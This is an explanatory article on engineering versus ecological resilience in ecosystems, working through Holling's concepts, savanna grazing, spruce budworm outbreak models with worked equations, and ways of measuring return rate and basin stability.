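# Engineering and ecological resilience, and the balance of efficiency and redundancy in ecosystems

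## What are the two kinds of resilience?

In ecology, resilience is the ability of an ecosystem to cope with disturbance, and ecologists use the word in two senses. Engineering resilience is how fast an ecosystem returns to its usual condition after a disturbance such as a fire or a drought. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can take before it turns into a different kind of system, as when a grassland becomes a thicket. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished the two in 1973 and gave them these names in 1996. An ecosystem can have a lot of one and little of the other. A pasture that recovers within weeks from every ordinary dry spell may still stop being a pasture after one severe drought, and Holling argued that managers who aim for steady output tend to create this vulnerability.

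### A ball in a landscape

The state of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment. For a pasture, these might be the amounts of grass, shrubs and soil water. A disturbance is an event that shifts the state, such as a drought or a month of heavy grazing. An equilibrium is a state the system stays in if nothing disturbs it, and the equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

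Ecologists often picture an ecosystem as a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys. The ball's position is the ecosystem's state, and the bottom of a valley is a stable equilibrium. A disturbance pushes the ball up the slope. After a small push it rolls back down, but a push that carries it over the ridge sends it into the next valley, where it stays. (In the simplest version, the ball moves through something thick, like honey, so it never overshoots the bottom.) Each valley is a basin of attraction, the set of states from which the system moves to the same regime, and the ridge between two valleys is a threshold. A regime is a way of behaving that the system's own feedbacks maintain. For instance, dense shrubs stay dominant by taking up the soil water that grass would need to come back. The system can still change a good deal within a regime. Predator and prey numbers, for example, may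 rise and fall in a regular cycle for centuries.

In the ball-and-valley picture, Gunderson (2000), in *Ecological Resilience*, a review of the field, matches engineering resilience to the slope of the valley's sides, since a steep slope brings the ball back quickly, and ecological resilience to the valley's width. A valley can be steep and narrow, or shallow and wide, so a system can have high resilience of one kind without having high resilience of the other.

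The landscape can also change shape. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, explain this with a raft. People stand on the raft next to a heavy weight, and their moving about is the disturbance. The range of movements that do not tip the raft is the basin of attraction of its upright position. As someone slowly adds to the weight, the raft stays upright but the range of safe movements shrinks. Eventually no range is left, and the raft flips over no matter what the people do. If the weight hung underneath, the raft would sink gradually and the people could see the trouble coming, but with the weight on top there may be very little warning. Ecologists worry about the same process in nature, where a slow change in conditions narrows the basin until a disturbance no larger than those the system has survived many times before pushes it out of the basin.

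### The names, and a trap in them

Holling (1973) used different terms for the two kinds of resilience in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, so readers who know the later literature can easily misread it. He used "stability" for the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, which is roughly engineering resilience. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He used "resilience" only for the ability to absorb change and still persist with the same relationships between populations, which later became ecological resilience.

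Other ecologists added to the confusion by using the same word for the opposite idea. Ludwig and colleagues cite Stuart Pimm's 1991 book, which defines resilience as how fast a displaced variable returns to equilibrium. An insect population that fluctuates widely but never dies out is highly resilient by Holling's definition, but may have low resilience by Pimm's. Holling's example was the spruce budworm forest of eastern Canada, which he thought persisted because of its severe insect outbreaks.

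Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave the two kinds of resilience separate names. Engineering resilience concerns behaviour near an equilibrium, and he measured it by resistance to disturbance and speed of return, though many authors use only the speed. Ecological resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes the variables and processes that control its behaviour. He linked engineering resilience with efficiency, constancy and predictability, and ecological resilience with persistence and change. He conceded that the "engineering" label is a little unfair to engineers, since designers of high-performance aircraft deliberately work at the edge of instability.

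Holling found that the two definitions rest on assumptions about how many equilibria a system has. If a system has only one equilibrium and returns to it from any state, no disturbance is too large for it to recover from, and the only thing left to measure is how it behaves as it returns. Ludwig and colleagues describe the simplest model of this kind, a linear one, and remark that it is useless for studying collapse because such a system cannot fail or surprise anyone. Ecological resilience requires a threshold, with another regime or extinction beyond it. Holling assumed that such thresholds exist in nature, though some ecologists doubted that alternative regimes exist where people have not interfered.

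Engineering resilience is still a meaningful measure in an ecosystem with many stable states, because the linear model is a fair approximation close to any one of them. However, a measurement made near one stable state does not describe the whole system.

### Fail-safe and safe-fail

People who think a system has only one stable state will design differently from people who think it may cross a threshold into another. Jones, Holling and Peterman (1975) describe the two policies in *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes*, using terms they credit to W. C. Clark. A fail-safe policy tries to prevent failure, while a safe-fail policy accepts that failure will happen and looks for systems that survive it easily. They define a system's liability as the probability of collapse times the cost of collapse. Fail-safe design aims to reduce the probability, and safe-fail design aims to reduce the cost.

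Their examples of fail-safe thinking are the safety engineering of nuclear plants, fixed health and environmental standards, and dams for flood control. They accepted that it works, but objected that its success encourages people to build ever larger systems, in which failure is very rare and very damaging. This prevents learning by trial and error, since no one can propose building a nuclear plant just to learn from its failure.

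Jones and colleagues illustrated the other policy with an anthropologist's account of a society in New Guinea. A taboo forbids the villagers to eat pigs except at certain ceremonies, so the herds grow until the pigs get into the gardens and neighbours begin to quarrel. When the quarrelling reaches a critical point, the village holds a ceremony and eats the pigs. This way of producing food is far from optimal, and the supply varies greatly, but the trouble is frequent, easy to notice and small enough to handle. Jones and colleagues suggested that such minor failures keep a system flexible and that it would slowly become rigid without them. They offered this as a hypothesis, and said the main question was whether a system needs occasional upsets to stay able to absorb the unexpected.

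Holling later paired fail-safe design with engineering resilience and safe-fail design with ecological resilience, but the match is rough. In its most careful form, as the 1975 paper describes it, fail-safe design first gives a system wide operating limits and then keeps it well inside them. An engineer who does this is already considering how much disturbance the system can absorb before it shifts to a different state, which is the concern of ecological resilience. The safe-fail view adds a concern for what happens after such a shift, and a suspicion that a system always kept near equilibrium may become able to absorb less disturbance.

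### A savanna under steady grazing

Holling used the savannas of eastern and southern Africa as an example of a shrinking valley. Two groups of grasses grow there. One has deep roots and withstands both drought and heavy grazing. The other turns sunlight into plant matter more efficiently and attracts grazers more, but it holds most of its mass in its leaves and suffers in droughts. Between bouts of grazing, the productive grasses have the advantage as long as there is no drought. When wild herds pass through and graze intensely, the advantage shifts for a time to the drought-resistant grasses, so both groups persist.

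A cattle rancher typically stocks the land at a moderate, constant level. This ends the intense pulses of grazing that had periodically allowed drought-resistant grasses to spread. The productive grasses spread instead and output rises, so in a normal year the pasture looks better than before. But the disappearing drought-resistant grasses had also protected the soil's capacity to hold water. Eventually the grass fails in a drought that the old mixture would have survived, and woody shrubs take over. The soil and hydrology also change, which can make the shift practically irreversible.

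Holling's chapter credits this analysis to Walker, Ludwig, Holling and Peterman and dates it 1969, which would make it older than his 1973 article. The date appears to be a misprint, probably caused by the volume number, which is 69. Gunderson lists an article by the same four people, with the same title, volume number and pages, in the *Journal of Ecology* for 1981.

Holling had already cited evidence for the last step, the persistence of the shrubs, from a 17-year experiment on desert rangeland in southern Arizona. The experimenters varied the intensity of grazing and found that once trees had grown large and dense enough to take most of the soil moisture, ending the grazing did not bring the grass back. But 17 years is a short time in the life of a woodland. Ludwig and colleagues describe a grazing model in which the grass collapses quickly and then recovers so slowly that an observer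 with a few decades of data would mistake the recovery for a second equilibrium.

The earlier step, from steady grazing to the loss of the drought-resistant grasses, is less certain. *Stable production versus resilience* (1980), a paper to the Grassland Society of Southern Africa, made much the same argument from an analysis of grass, woody plants, soil moisture and stocking rate. It argued that savanna under good management may become more vulnerable to severe degradation than savanna that has at least periodically been overgrazed. Other accounts attribute the shift from grass to shrubs to the amount of grazing and do not mention its timing. In Gunderson's version, heavy grazing thins out the perennial grasses and lets woody plants in. *Effects of Fire and Herbivory on the Stability of Savanna Ecosystems* (2003) adds that more grazing leaves less dry grass to burn, so fires are weaker and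 do less damage to trees. All of these processes could operate on the same land, but they call for different remedies. The rancher should keep fewer cattle if the problem is the amount of grazing, but if the problem is its steadiness, fewer cattle at a constant level would not help, and the land needs bouts of hard grazing with rest in between. An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the total amount of grazing fixed and varying only its timing, but Holling's chapter does not report one.

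Holling also saw this pattern in salmon fisheries on the west coast of North America. Hatcheries made catches larger and more predictable, and fishermen responded by investing more and fishing harder. The less productive wild stocks began to die out locally, and the industry came to depend on a few artificially supported stocks, whose productivity then started to decline. From cases like these, he concluded that reducing the variability of a living system reduces its resilience.

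### Body temperature as a counterexample

Holling looked for a counterexample to the rule and found one in physiology. Birds and mammals keep their body temperature within a narrow band, not far below the level that would kill them, and their metabolism needs about ten times as much energy as a cold-blooded animal's. They are among the most successful animals on Earth, although the reasoning about the savanna suggests they should be fragile.

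To see whether the rule held even here, Holling collected published figures on the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive, and sorted the animals into three groups by how much their temperature varies. Cold-blooded land animals, which are exposed to every change in air temperature, tolerate a range of about 40 degrees Celsius. Cold-blooded water animals, whose surroundings vary less, tolerate about 30 degrees, and birds and mammals about 20. So the range does shrink as internal temperature becomes steadier, and Holling concluded that reduced variability "inevitably leads to loss of resilience in that part of the system being regulated".

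Holling attributes the success of birds and mammals partly to the way they control their temperature. They have five separate mechanisms, ranging from evaporative cooling to metabolic heat production. None is especially efficient alone, but each works over a somewhat different range of conditions, and the ranges overlap, so if one fails or reaches its limit, others can still act. He saw the same arrangement in the many antelope species that shape the vegetation of the East African savanna, each with its own habits and its own response to a change in the weather, and he compared it to an investor's portfolio. He also argues that birds and mammals have given up tolerance of changes in their internal temperature in exchange for tolerance of a much wider range of external conditions. Their steady, high body temperature lets them be active in both cold and heat and live in places where a lizard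 can't.

The comparison is weak evidence for the general rule. The chapter gives three rounded figures, without listing the species or showing the spread within each group. Three groups can be ranked in only six orders, so the predicted order would occur by chance one time in six. The groups also differ in ancestry and in much of their physiology, and the cause could run the other way, since an animal whose tissues tolerate only a narrow range of temperatures has more need of tight control. Even if steady body temperature came first, the most likely mechanism is evolution over many generations, in which animals lose the ability to survive internal temperatures they never experience. That may well be true, but it is a different process from the one on the ranch, where some grasses crowd out others within a rancher's working life.

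Holling's 1973 article includes a broader comparison that supports the same rule. K. E. F. Watt had analysed thirty years of survey data on every major forest insect in Canada. Insect populations in extreme climates fluctuated more, and coped better with extremes, than those in milder regions. This comparison is also between places with different histories; nobody made a variable population steady and tested whether its tolerance shrank. The two comparisons make the rule plausible as a tendency, but they are far from showing that it holds "inevitably".

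The body-temperature case also narrows what the rule can mean. A mammal's tissues have lost resilience to changes in their own temperature, while the whole animal has gained resilience to changes in the weather. Calling a system resilient therefore means little without specifying which part is resilient and to what. Steadiness alone cannot have ruined the savanna, or it would have ruined mammals too. Constant stocking drove out the drought-resistant grasses, the controls that had sustained the savanna through dry years, whereas a constant body temperature keeps all five of a mammal's control mechanisms in regular use.

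## How did spruce budworm outbreaks lead to the idea, and does the explanation hold?

In 1973, Holling defined stability and resilience straight after describing the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat conifer needles. The budworm lives from Virginia to Labrador and west into Canada's Northwest Territories, and has one generation a year. Despite its name, it harms balsam fir the most. White spruce suffers moderately, black spruce only slightly, and birch not at all.

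In most years the spruce budworm is so rare that people can barely find it. In favourable conditions, its numbers can grow a thousandfold in three or four years, according to Clark, Jones and Holling (1979), in *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*. The outbreak spreads over thousands of square kilometres and collapses after 7 to 16 years, often leaving many of the trees dead. Tree rings record outbreaks in eastern North America back to 1704. Clark, Jones and Holling put the usual cycle at 30 to 45 years, but Clark and Holling (1979), in *Process Models, Equilibrium Structures, and Population Dynamics*, described irregular outbreaks 30 to 70 years apart.

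Holling explained that between outbreaks, young fir grows in dense stands with spruce and birch and gradually crowds them out. An outbreak kills most of the mature fir but spares the birch and much of the spruce, so both remain in the forest. Fir survives because it regenerates well, and the new stands feed later generations of budworm. Holling thought an outbreak needed both mature fir and a run of unusually dry years.

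By Holling's definitions, the budworm population is highly unstable, but the system of insects and trees is resilient because the outbreaks keep renewing the forest. The low budworm population of the quiet years is not resilient itself, since it repeatedly gives way to outbreaks.

### How birds lose control

Birds were central to Holling's explanation of the quiet years between outbreaks. In his 1996 chapter, he wrote that 35 species of insect-eating birds set the timing of budworm outbreaks. Some species eat a modest share of the caterpillars over a wide range of caterpillar densities, while others eat a large share over a narrow range. The species also differ in the density at which they have the most effect. Together they maintain predation on the budworm even when the numbers of any one species fluctuate, much as overlapping mechanisms keep a mammal's temperature steady.

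When caterpillars are very scarce, birds eat only those they happen to find. As caterpillars become more common, birds learn to search for them, so each caterpillar's risk of being eaten rises. This holds the population down. But a bird can eat only so much in a day, and territorial behaviour limits how many birds can live in a patch of forest. Once the birds are eating all they can, additional caterpillars lower the risk to each one. The population then grows faster the larger it gets, until it runs short of food.

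The evidence for this control was indirect. Clark and Holling noted that sampling budworm accurately at low density is impractical, so ordinary statistical methods could not capture the birds' effect. They estimated it from the birds' body size, appetite and way of searching, in three groups: small tree-feeding birds such as warblers, medium-sized birds such as white-throated sparrows, and larger birds such as grosbeaks. Their computer simulation produced outbreaks about 35 years apart when predation was anywhere in the estimated range, but Clark and colleagues report that it produced cycles of 8 to 12 years when predation was lower. The long quiet period in the simulation therefore depended on predation that nobody had measured directly at low budworm densities.

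### The 1978 model

In *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978) reduced the explanation to a few equations. They separated fast changes from slow ones. Budworm can multiply several hundredfold in a few years, but trees need 7 to 10 years to replace their foliage and live for 100 to 150 years. The researchers could therefore work out how budworm numbers would change in a fixed forest, then let the forest change.

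If B is the number of budworm larvae per acre, its rate of change is

dB/dt = gB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²)

The term gB is growth when food is plentiful. A budworm population can increase fivefold in a year, which gives g a value of about 1.6. The factor (1 − B/K) reduces growth as food runs short, where K is the number of larvae that the foliage can support. The last term is the rate at which birds eat larvae. Its upper limit is β, which the modellers first estimated at 20,000 to 36,000 larvae per acre per year. The constant α is the larval density at which the birds eat half of that maximum. Because B is squared, predation falls faster than the budworm population when larvae are scarce.

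Measuring budworm density in units of α leaves only two parameters. Let x = B/α, q = K/α and r = αg/β. Apart from x = 0, where there are no budworm, the equilibria are the values of x that satisfy

r(1 − x/q) = x/(1 + x²)

The left side is the growth rate per larva, a straight line that starts at r and falls to zero when x reaches q. The right side is the death rate per larva from predation, which climbs to a peak of 0.5 at x = 1 and then declines as the birds become full. The line can cross this humped curve once or three times, apart from borderline cases where it just touches the curve.

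For r = 0.5 and q = 10, multiplying out gives x³ − 10x² + 21x − 10 = 0, which factors as (x − 2)(x² − 8x + 5) = 0. The three solutions are 0.683, 2 and 7.317. Comparing growth with predation on either side of each solution shows which equilibria are stable.

| Budworm density x | Growth per larva | Predation per larva | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.400 | rises |
| 0.683 | 0.466 | 0.466 | low equilibrium |
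| 1 | 0.450 | 0.500 | falls |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | threshold |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.235 | rises |
| 7.317 | 0.134 | 0.134 | outbreak equilibrium |
| 9 | 0.050 | 0.110 | falls |

A population below 2 moves to 0.683, where birds control it, and one above 2 moves to 7.317, where food limits it. The density of 2 is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one that forms the threshold between the two basins of attraction. A disturbance has to nearly triple the low population to start an outbreak in this forest.

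### How a growing forest sets off an outbreak

The model represents forest growth as an increase in branch area. Birds search branches for larvae, so α, the number of larvae per acre at which birds eat at half their maximum rate, increases in proportion to branch area. So does K, which represents the larvae's food supply. Their ratio q therefore stays the same as the forest grows, but r increases. With the same number of larvae per branch, an older forest has many more larvae per acre, but the maximum number that birds can eat per acre is unchanged.

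As r rises with q still at 10, the low equilibrium and the threshold move towards each other. At r = 0.55 they are at about 0.93 and 1.40, so a 50% increase in budworm density is now enough to start an outbreak. Just below r = 0.56 they meet at a density of about 1.14 and disappear, in what is called a fold. Above this value of r, the only stable equilibrium is the outbreak, at about 7.7, and the budworm increases towards it without any disturbance. Dry years could still make the outbreak start earlier, but forest growth alone is enough to cause one, unlike in Holling's 1973 account.

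The outbreak then kills trees, and r falls. When r drops back below 0.56, the low equilibrium and the threshold reappear, but the budworm population is far above the threshold and stays at outbreak density. It collapses only when r reaches about 0.384, where the outbreak equilibrium meets the threshold at a density of about 4.8 and both vanish. The population then drops to about 0.44. When r is between about 0.384 and 0.56, the same forest can hold few budworm or many, depending on its history. This dependence is called hysteresis.

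Using q = 10 makes the arithmetic easy, but Ludwig and colleagues estimated q at about 302 for New Brunswick. Under their fold conditions, the low state then disappears when r rises above about 0.50, and the outbreak state disappears when r falls below about 0.013. A fully mature forest has an r of about 0.99. (Their text prints 1.72, but the values they list give the 0.994 in their table.) So the low state disappears when the forest has about half its full branch area, but the outbreak state would last until only about one percent of the branches remained.

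Something other than the loss of branches must end a real outbreak sooner. The modellers also included the trees' energy reserve, which recovers when the trees are healthy and falls as budworm eat the foliage. With realistic values, the reserve ran out during an outbreak and the forest collapsed. They acknowledged that their equations were not valid once many trees had died, and suggested making the food supply fall sharply as trees weaken. The version they solved could simulate only one outbreak, after which they would restart it with young trees.

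That outbreak cycle ended in year 43, close to the 40 years or so they considered typical. This is encouraging but a weak test, because they took the final parameter values largely from the larger simulation, which they used as a stand-in for the real forest. The model's similar behaviour is therefore not independent support. The model shows that birds, food and slow tree growth could produce outbreaks like those in the record, but other mechanisms might produce them too.

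### Spraying in New Brunswick

From the early 1950s, New Brunswick sprayed insecticide from aircraft to control the budworm. As intended, the spraying saved foliage, delayed the death of trees and protected the pulp and paper industry, which built more mills. But it also left moderate numbers of budworm feeding on partly protected foliage over ever larger areas. By the early 1970s, Holling believed that the forest, and the economy with it, had become vulnerable to an outbreak more intense and extensive than any before.

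Ludwig and colleagues offered an explanation for this "perpetual outbreak". In their model, trees cannot survive a sustained outbreak if the budworm use energy at more than a quarter of the maximum rate set by the trees' growth and reserves. They estimated that an unsprayed outbreak uses energy at 0.71 of that maximum, so the trees die and the insects starve. Spraying can kill enough budworm to keep the trees alive but too few to return the population to its low state. Insects and trees then both persist at fairly high levels, and the spraying has to continue.

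This policy became more expensive as oil prices rose, and public concern about the pesticides' health effects forced the province to change how it used them. When Clark and his co-workers began advising the province, one of the managers' main goals was to reduce the stock of standing timber to a more economical level. Clark and his colleagues found that the stock was already badly depleted, and that every workable long-term policy required less cutting, more effort to grow trees, or both. In the late 1970s, an official inventory confirmed that there would not be enough wood for the existing mills. The province responded with a new law that reorganized forest licences and management.

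Holling treated New Brunswick as an example of the pattern he had seen on ranches and in salmon fisheries, where successfully stabilizing one quantity leads to a crisis. But by his own account, the wood ran short partly because of persistent defoliation and partly because of past harvesting, which would have reduced the stock even without budworm. The crisis he describes was also a timber shortage, not the unprecedented outbreak he had warned of. The case is good evidence that spraying hid a growing problem and encouraged people to build too many mills, but much weaker evidence that the forest had moved closer to an ecological threshold.

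Clark and Holling also compared their theory more directly with the province's records. They divided New Brunswick into 393 blocks of forest connected by flying moths, started the simulation from the conditions of 1953, and applied the historical rules for spraying and harvesting. The simulation got the average for the province roughly right, with frequent small fluctuations in place of the old boom and bust, but it got the geography wrong. The real outbreak stalled in central New Brunswick and reached the north only in the late 1960s, while the simulated one quickly spread everywhere. Clark and Holling thought the comparison could be used to argue for provisionally accepting the theory or for totally rejecting it, and that either argument would be largely sterile. The mismatch might have come from a small error in the starting conditions or from a basic mistake about how budworm populations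 work.

### Royama's objection

Some of the strongest criticism of the two-state explanation came from a reanalysis of the field data it was built on. Royama (1984), in *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana*, concluded that budworm numbers in New Brunswick rise and fall in a slow oscillation, with an average period of about 35 years over the last two centuries. In this analysis, the population has no low equilibrium to escape from and no outbreak equilibrium to jump to.

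In Royama's account, the oscillation comes from deaths among the larger caterpillars. Parasitoids, insects whose young develop inside a caterpillar and kill it, cause some of these deaths, and disease probably causes others. He could not identify the most important cause, which he called "the fifth agent". It killed large numbers of larvae without clear symptoms as the population declined in the late 1950s. He ruled out predation, food shortage and weather as causes of the basic oscillation, and so rejected the earlier explanation that birds held the population down and starvation ended the outbreak.

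Natural enemies can produce such a cycle because they respond late. Parasitoids multiply when caterpillars are plentiful, and they are still numerous after the caterpillars have begun to decline, so they push the population well below its average. With few hosts left, the parasitoids decline as well, and the budworm slowly recovers. A simple equation shows how this can give long cycles around a single equilibrium. Let n be the logarithm of budworm density relative to its long-run average, and suppose that

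n(next year) = 1.92 × n(this year) − 0.95 × n(last year)

The numbers are illustrative, and the last term represents the delayed effect of enemies. The only equilibrium is n = 0, but a disturbed population repeatedly overshoots it, in swings about 36 years long. The swings would slowly die away without further disturbance, but ordinary variation in the weather is enough to keep them going.

Clark and Holling had attributed province-wide outbreaks to moths that fly between areas and overwhelm the local predators. Royama argued that egg-carrying moths can speed up a local increase but cannot start one, because the surveys showed populations across New Brunswick rising and falling together. He instead applied a result by the statistician P. A. P. Moran, who had shown that separate populations with the same kind of internal cycle become synchronized if they experience similar weather, even if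 the weather itself has no cycle.

The 1978 model and Royama's account both produce a single repeating cycle. The model has low and outbreak equilibria only while the forest is held fixed, and once the trees can grow, die and regenerate, the full system cycles. The two accounts disagree about what happens during the cycle. In the 1978 model, budworm stay near a low equilibrium for decades, cross a fold as the trees mature, and crash when they have destroyed their food. In Royama's account, their numbers are always drifting up or down, and natural enemies reduce them even where food remains.

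### What later studies found

Pollock, McDougall and colleagues (2017), including Royama, examined the decline in detail in *Mechanisms underlying spruce budworm outbreak processes as elucidated by a 14-year study*. They sampled budworm in three New Brunswick plots from 1981 to 1994, often enough to trace survival through almost the whole season. They reared some of the insects in the laboratory to find out what was killing them, and compared survival there with survival in the forest to estimate the effect of predators.

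Yearly changes in population closely followed the survival of caterpillars after winter dormancy. Natural enemies caused most of the deaths in that period, and parasitic wasps and flies were by far the most important of those the laboratory could detect. But no single enemy controlled the cycle, and some minor ones played a significant part, so the researchers concluded that one has to consider the enemies together. Changes in the three plots also resembled those in surveys of the whole province, which makes it less likely that the plots were unusual.

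These results support Royama on why outbreaks end. They provide much less evidence about how outbreaks begin, because the study covered only the peak and the decline, and the threshold in the 1978 model lies at low density. The longer record is limited in a different way, because it describes a population that people were trying to control. Royama, MacKinnon and colleagues (2005), in *Analysis of Spruce Bud Worm Outbreak Cycles in New Brunswick, Canada*, worked from surveys that the province had carried out every year since 1952 as part of its insecticide programme.

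Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues (2016), in *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm*, reviewed a century of debate about the insect, comparing the two-state explanation and Royama's oscillation with a 1920s idea that forestry caused outbreaks by favouring the trees budworm eat. Intensive studies of the 1980s outbreak supported Royama's main claim but indicated that the quality of the host trees mattered more than he had proposed. More recent work supported parts of all three explanations.

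A kind of threshold reappears in the work on rising populations. When moths are very scarce, many may fail to find a mate, and natural enemies may take a larger share of the caterpillars. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, meaning that individuals do worse when their population is sparse. If the effect is strong enough, a small population shrinks unless it passes a certain density, and Pureswaran and colleagues report that moths arriving from elsewhere might raise it above that density. Something similar happens at x = 2 in the worked example, where each caterpillar's risk from birds falls as the population grows. Enemies could therefore drive the decline, as Royama argued, while a threshold still helps determine when the next rise begins. Testing this possibility requires intensive studies of low-density populations, which the reviewers called for.

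The budworm forest fits Holling's observation that a system can fluctuate violently and still persist, whichever explanation is right. Holling also used the budworm as an example of a population leaving one basin of attraction for another. That example is now doubtful, so it should not count as strong evidence that ecosystems have thresholds, and the case for thresholds has to rest on other ecosystems.

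### Treating populations before they rise

A new outbreak has been building in eastern Canada since 2006, and an early intervention programme began in New Brunswick in 2014. It looks for budworm populations that are still low but rising and treats them to keep them low, whereas the old spraying protected foliage once budworm were already abundant.

The threshold gives a reason to expect this to work. In the forest with r = 0.5 and q = 10, a population at x = 3 is growing toward an outbreak. Killing half of it brings it to 1.5, below the threshold, and the birds then reduce it to 0.683 without further treatment. At x = 7, killing half would leave it at 3.5 and the outbreak would resume. Early treatment needs to kill a smaller share of the insects, and its effect lasts. If the population is instead in the rising part of a slow oscillation around one equilibrium, treatment in a single year only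 delays the rise, because the enemies that would end it are still scarce, and managers would have to treat repeatedly.

Low budworm numbers in New Brunswick during treatment therefore do not favour either account, since repeated treatment could keep numbers low under both. Comparing the province with untreated forest in Quebec can help show whether the treatment works, but not why. A better test would be to stop treatment in some areas, continue it in similar ones, and see whether budworm numbers stay low where it stopped. The areas would have to be young forest because, with the 1978 estimates, a stand with more than about half its full branch area has no low equilibrium, so budworm would increase there after treatment stopped whichever explanation is right. Moths flying in from Quebec would also complicate the result, because they could push a treated population back over a threshold and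 make it look as though there were no threshold.

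## How is each kind measured, and does one reveal the other?

Ecologists can measure engineering resilience by timing a system's recovery from a small disturbance, caused either by them or by the weather. Ecological resilience is harder to measure, because finding the edge of a basin of attraction means pushing the system to it, and pushing too far may ruin the lake or forest under study. It would be safer to infer how large a disturbance the system could survive from how quickly it recovers from small ones, and in the budworm model this is sometimes possible.

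### The return rate

Near a stable equilibrium, a small deviation shrinks by about the same proportion in each unit of time. The return rate is how fast it shrinks, and its inverse, the return time, is the time until about 37% of the deviation is left. For a single population with density x and growth dx/dt = f(x), the return rate is −f′(x) at the equilibrium, so it is high if a small rise in density strongly reduces growth.

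When several species interact, a deviation in one spreads to the others. Close to equilibrium, the deviations approximately follow dy/dt = Ay, where y lists the deviations and A, the community matrix, gives the effect of each species' deviation on its own growth and on the growth of every other species. Some combinations of deviations keep their proportions as they shrink, each at a rate given by an eigenvalue of A. The combination that shrinks most slowly outlasts the others, so its eigenvalue, called the dominant eigenvalue, determines the long-run rate of recovery. The return rate is the real part of this eigenvalue with its sign reversed.

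The return rate is the most common measure of stability in theoretical ecology, but it can badly misdescribe the early part of a recovery. Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman (2015), in *Resilience, reactivity and variability*, give an example with two species that benefit each other. Each species alone would return to equilibrium at a rate of 1, but species 2 has a strong effect on species 1 (2.5), while species 1 has a weak effect on species 2 (0.1). The eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, so the return rate is 0.5. Suppose a disturbance raises both species by the same amount. The extra individuals of species 2 increase species 1 further, and the distance from equilibrium at first grows at a rate of 0.3. After two units of time, 73% of the original distance remains, whereas steady decay at the return rate would have left 37%.

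Ecologists call a system reactive if it amplifies some small disturbances before it recovers. Reactivity may be common in large communities. Yang, Coyte and colleagues studied model communities of S species in which each pair interacts with probability C (*Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability*, 2023). If the interaction strengths are random with standard deviation σ, and each species limits itself with strength d, the community is reactive when σ√(2SC) is greater than d, but unstable only when σ√(SC) is greater than d. With σ = 0.1, C = 0.25 and d = 1, the community is reactive above 200 species and unstable above 400. A community of 300 species would therefore be stable by the usual test but still amplify some disturbances. In their food-web simulations, reactivity could predict extinctions better than the usual stability measures when disturbances were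 frequent, since a new one may arrive before the last has died away.

Rare species add to the gap between early and late recovery. For example, a community might have two species that do not interact, a common one that returns at a rate of 1 and a rare one that returns at 0.05. If a disturbance displaces both equally, the total deviation shrinks at about 0.5 at first, then at only 0.05 once the common species has recovered. Säterberg, Jonsson and colleagues (2019), in *A potential role for rare species in ecosystem dynamics*, found this pattern in models of seven real food webs, each simulated in 100 versions. The most common species often governed the initial return, and rare species mattered more as recovery went on. The pattern in the initial return did not hold in other networks where species differed in how strongly they limited themselves. Still, a field study that follows a community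 for a few weeks may be measuring the recovery of its common species, while the theoretical return rate mostly reflects its rare ones.

Many field studies measure how much a system fluctuates from year to year instead of timing its recovery. Arnoldi and colleagues proved that a suitably defined measure of steadiness under constant random disturbance always lies between the slowest initial rate of recovery and the long-term return rate. Of these three measures, the long-term rate therefore always makes a system look most stable.

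### The size of the basin

The simplest measure of ecological resilience is the distance from the equilibrium to the threshold. This distance is clear for one population, but in a system of fifty species it depends on the direction, and researchers may not know which direction matters.

In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) proposed measuring the basin's volume instead. Basin stability is the share of random disturbances from which a system returns. To estimate it, a researcher chooses a range of states, draws starting points from it at random, and runs a simulation from each. If M of T runs return to the original regime, the estimate S is M/T, with a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/T). For 500 runs the error is at most about 0.022, regardless of how many species the model has.

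The method needs a model that is accurate far from equilibrium, where ecologists usually have the least data. It can also fail for unusual basins. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) found that estimates remain meaningful when the boundary between basins is fractal, but become unreliable when a basin is riddled with holes from which the system settles into a different state.

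Basin stability also counts a return after a week the same as a return after a thousand years. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) therefore proposed counting only returns that meet a further condition, such as a time limit, and applied this to a model of the global carbon cycle. With a time limit, the measure combines elements of both kinds of resilience.

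### Speed and distance in the budworm model

The scaled budworm model has only one variable, so both measures are easy to calculate. The table uses q = 10 and three stages of forest growth. The model's unit of time changes with r, so the last column converts return times to years, using a budworm growth rate of 1.6 per year.

| r | Regime | Density x | Return rate | Distance to threshold | Return time (years) |
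|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | low | 0.683 | 0.203 | 1.317 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | outbreak | 7.317 | 0.237 | 5.317 | 1.3 |
| 0.55 | low | 0.932 | 0.086 | 0.468 | 4.0 |
| 0.55 | outbreak | 7.669 | 0.298 | 6.269 | 1.2 |
| 0.559 | low | 1.085 | 0.020 | 0.108 | 17.5 |

At r = 0.5, the population returns to the low and outbreak states at similar speeds, but the outbreak state is four times as far from the threshold. No one could infer this difference from the return rates alone. However, the fourfold difference applies only when distance is measured in number of larvae. The difference is much smaller in proportional terms, since the low population must grow 2.9-fold to cross the threshold and the outbreak population must shrink 3.7-fold.

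The return rate is more informative when tracking the same state over time. Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.55, the low state's return rate falls by more than half and its distance to the threshold by almost two-thirds. Both are almost zero at r = 0.559, just before the fold. They shrink together because the growth curve between the equilibrium and the threshold is nearly a parabola close to a fold, so the return rate, which is the curve's steepness at the equilibrium, is nearly proportional to that distance. The return rate is 0.185 times the distance at both r = 0.55 and r = 0.559.

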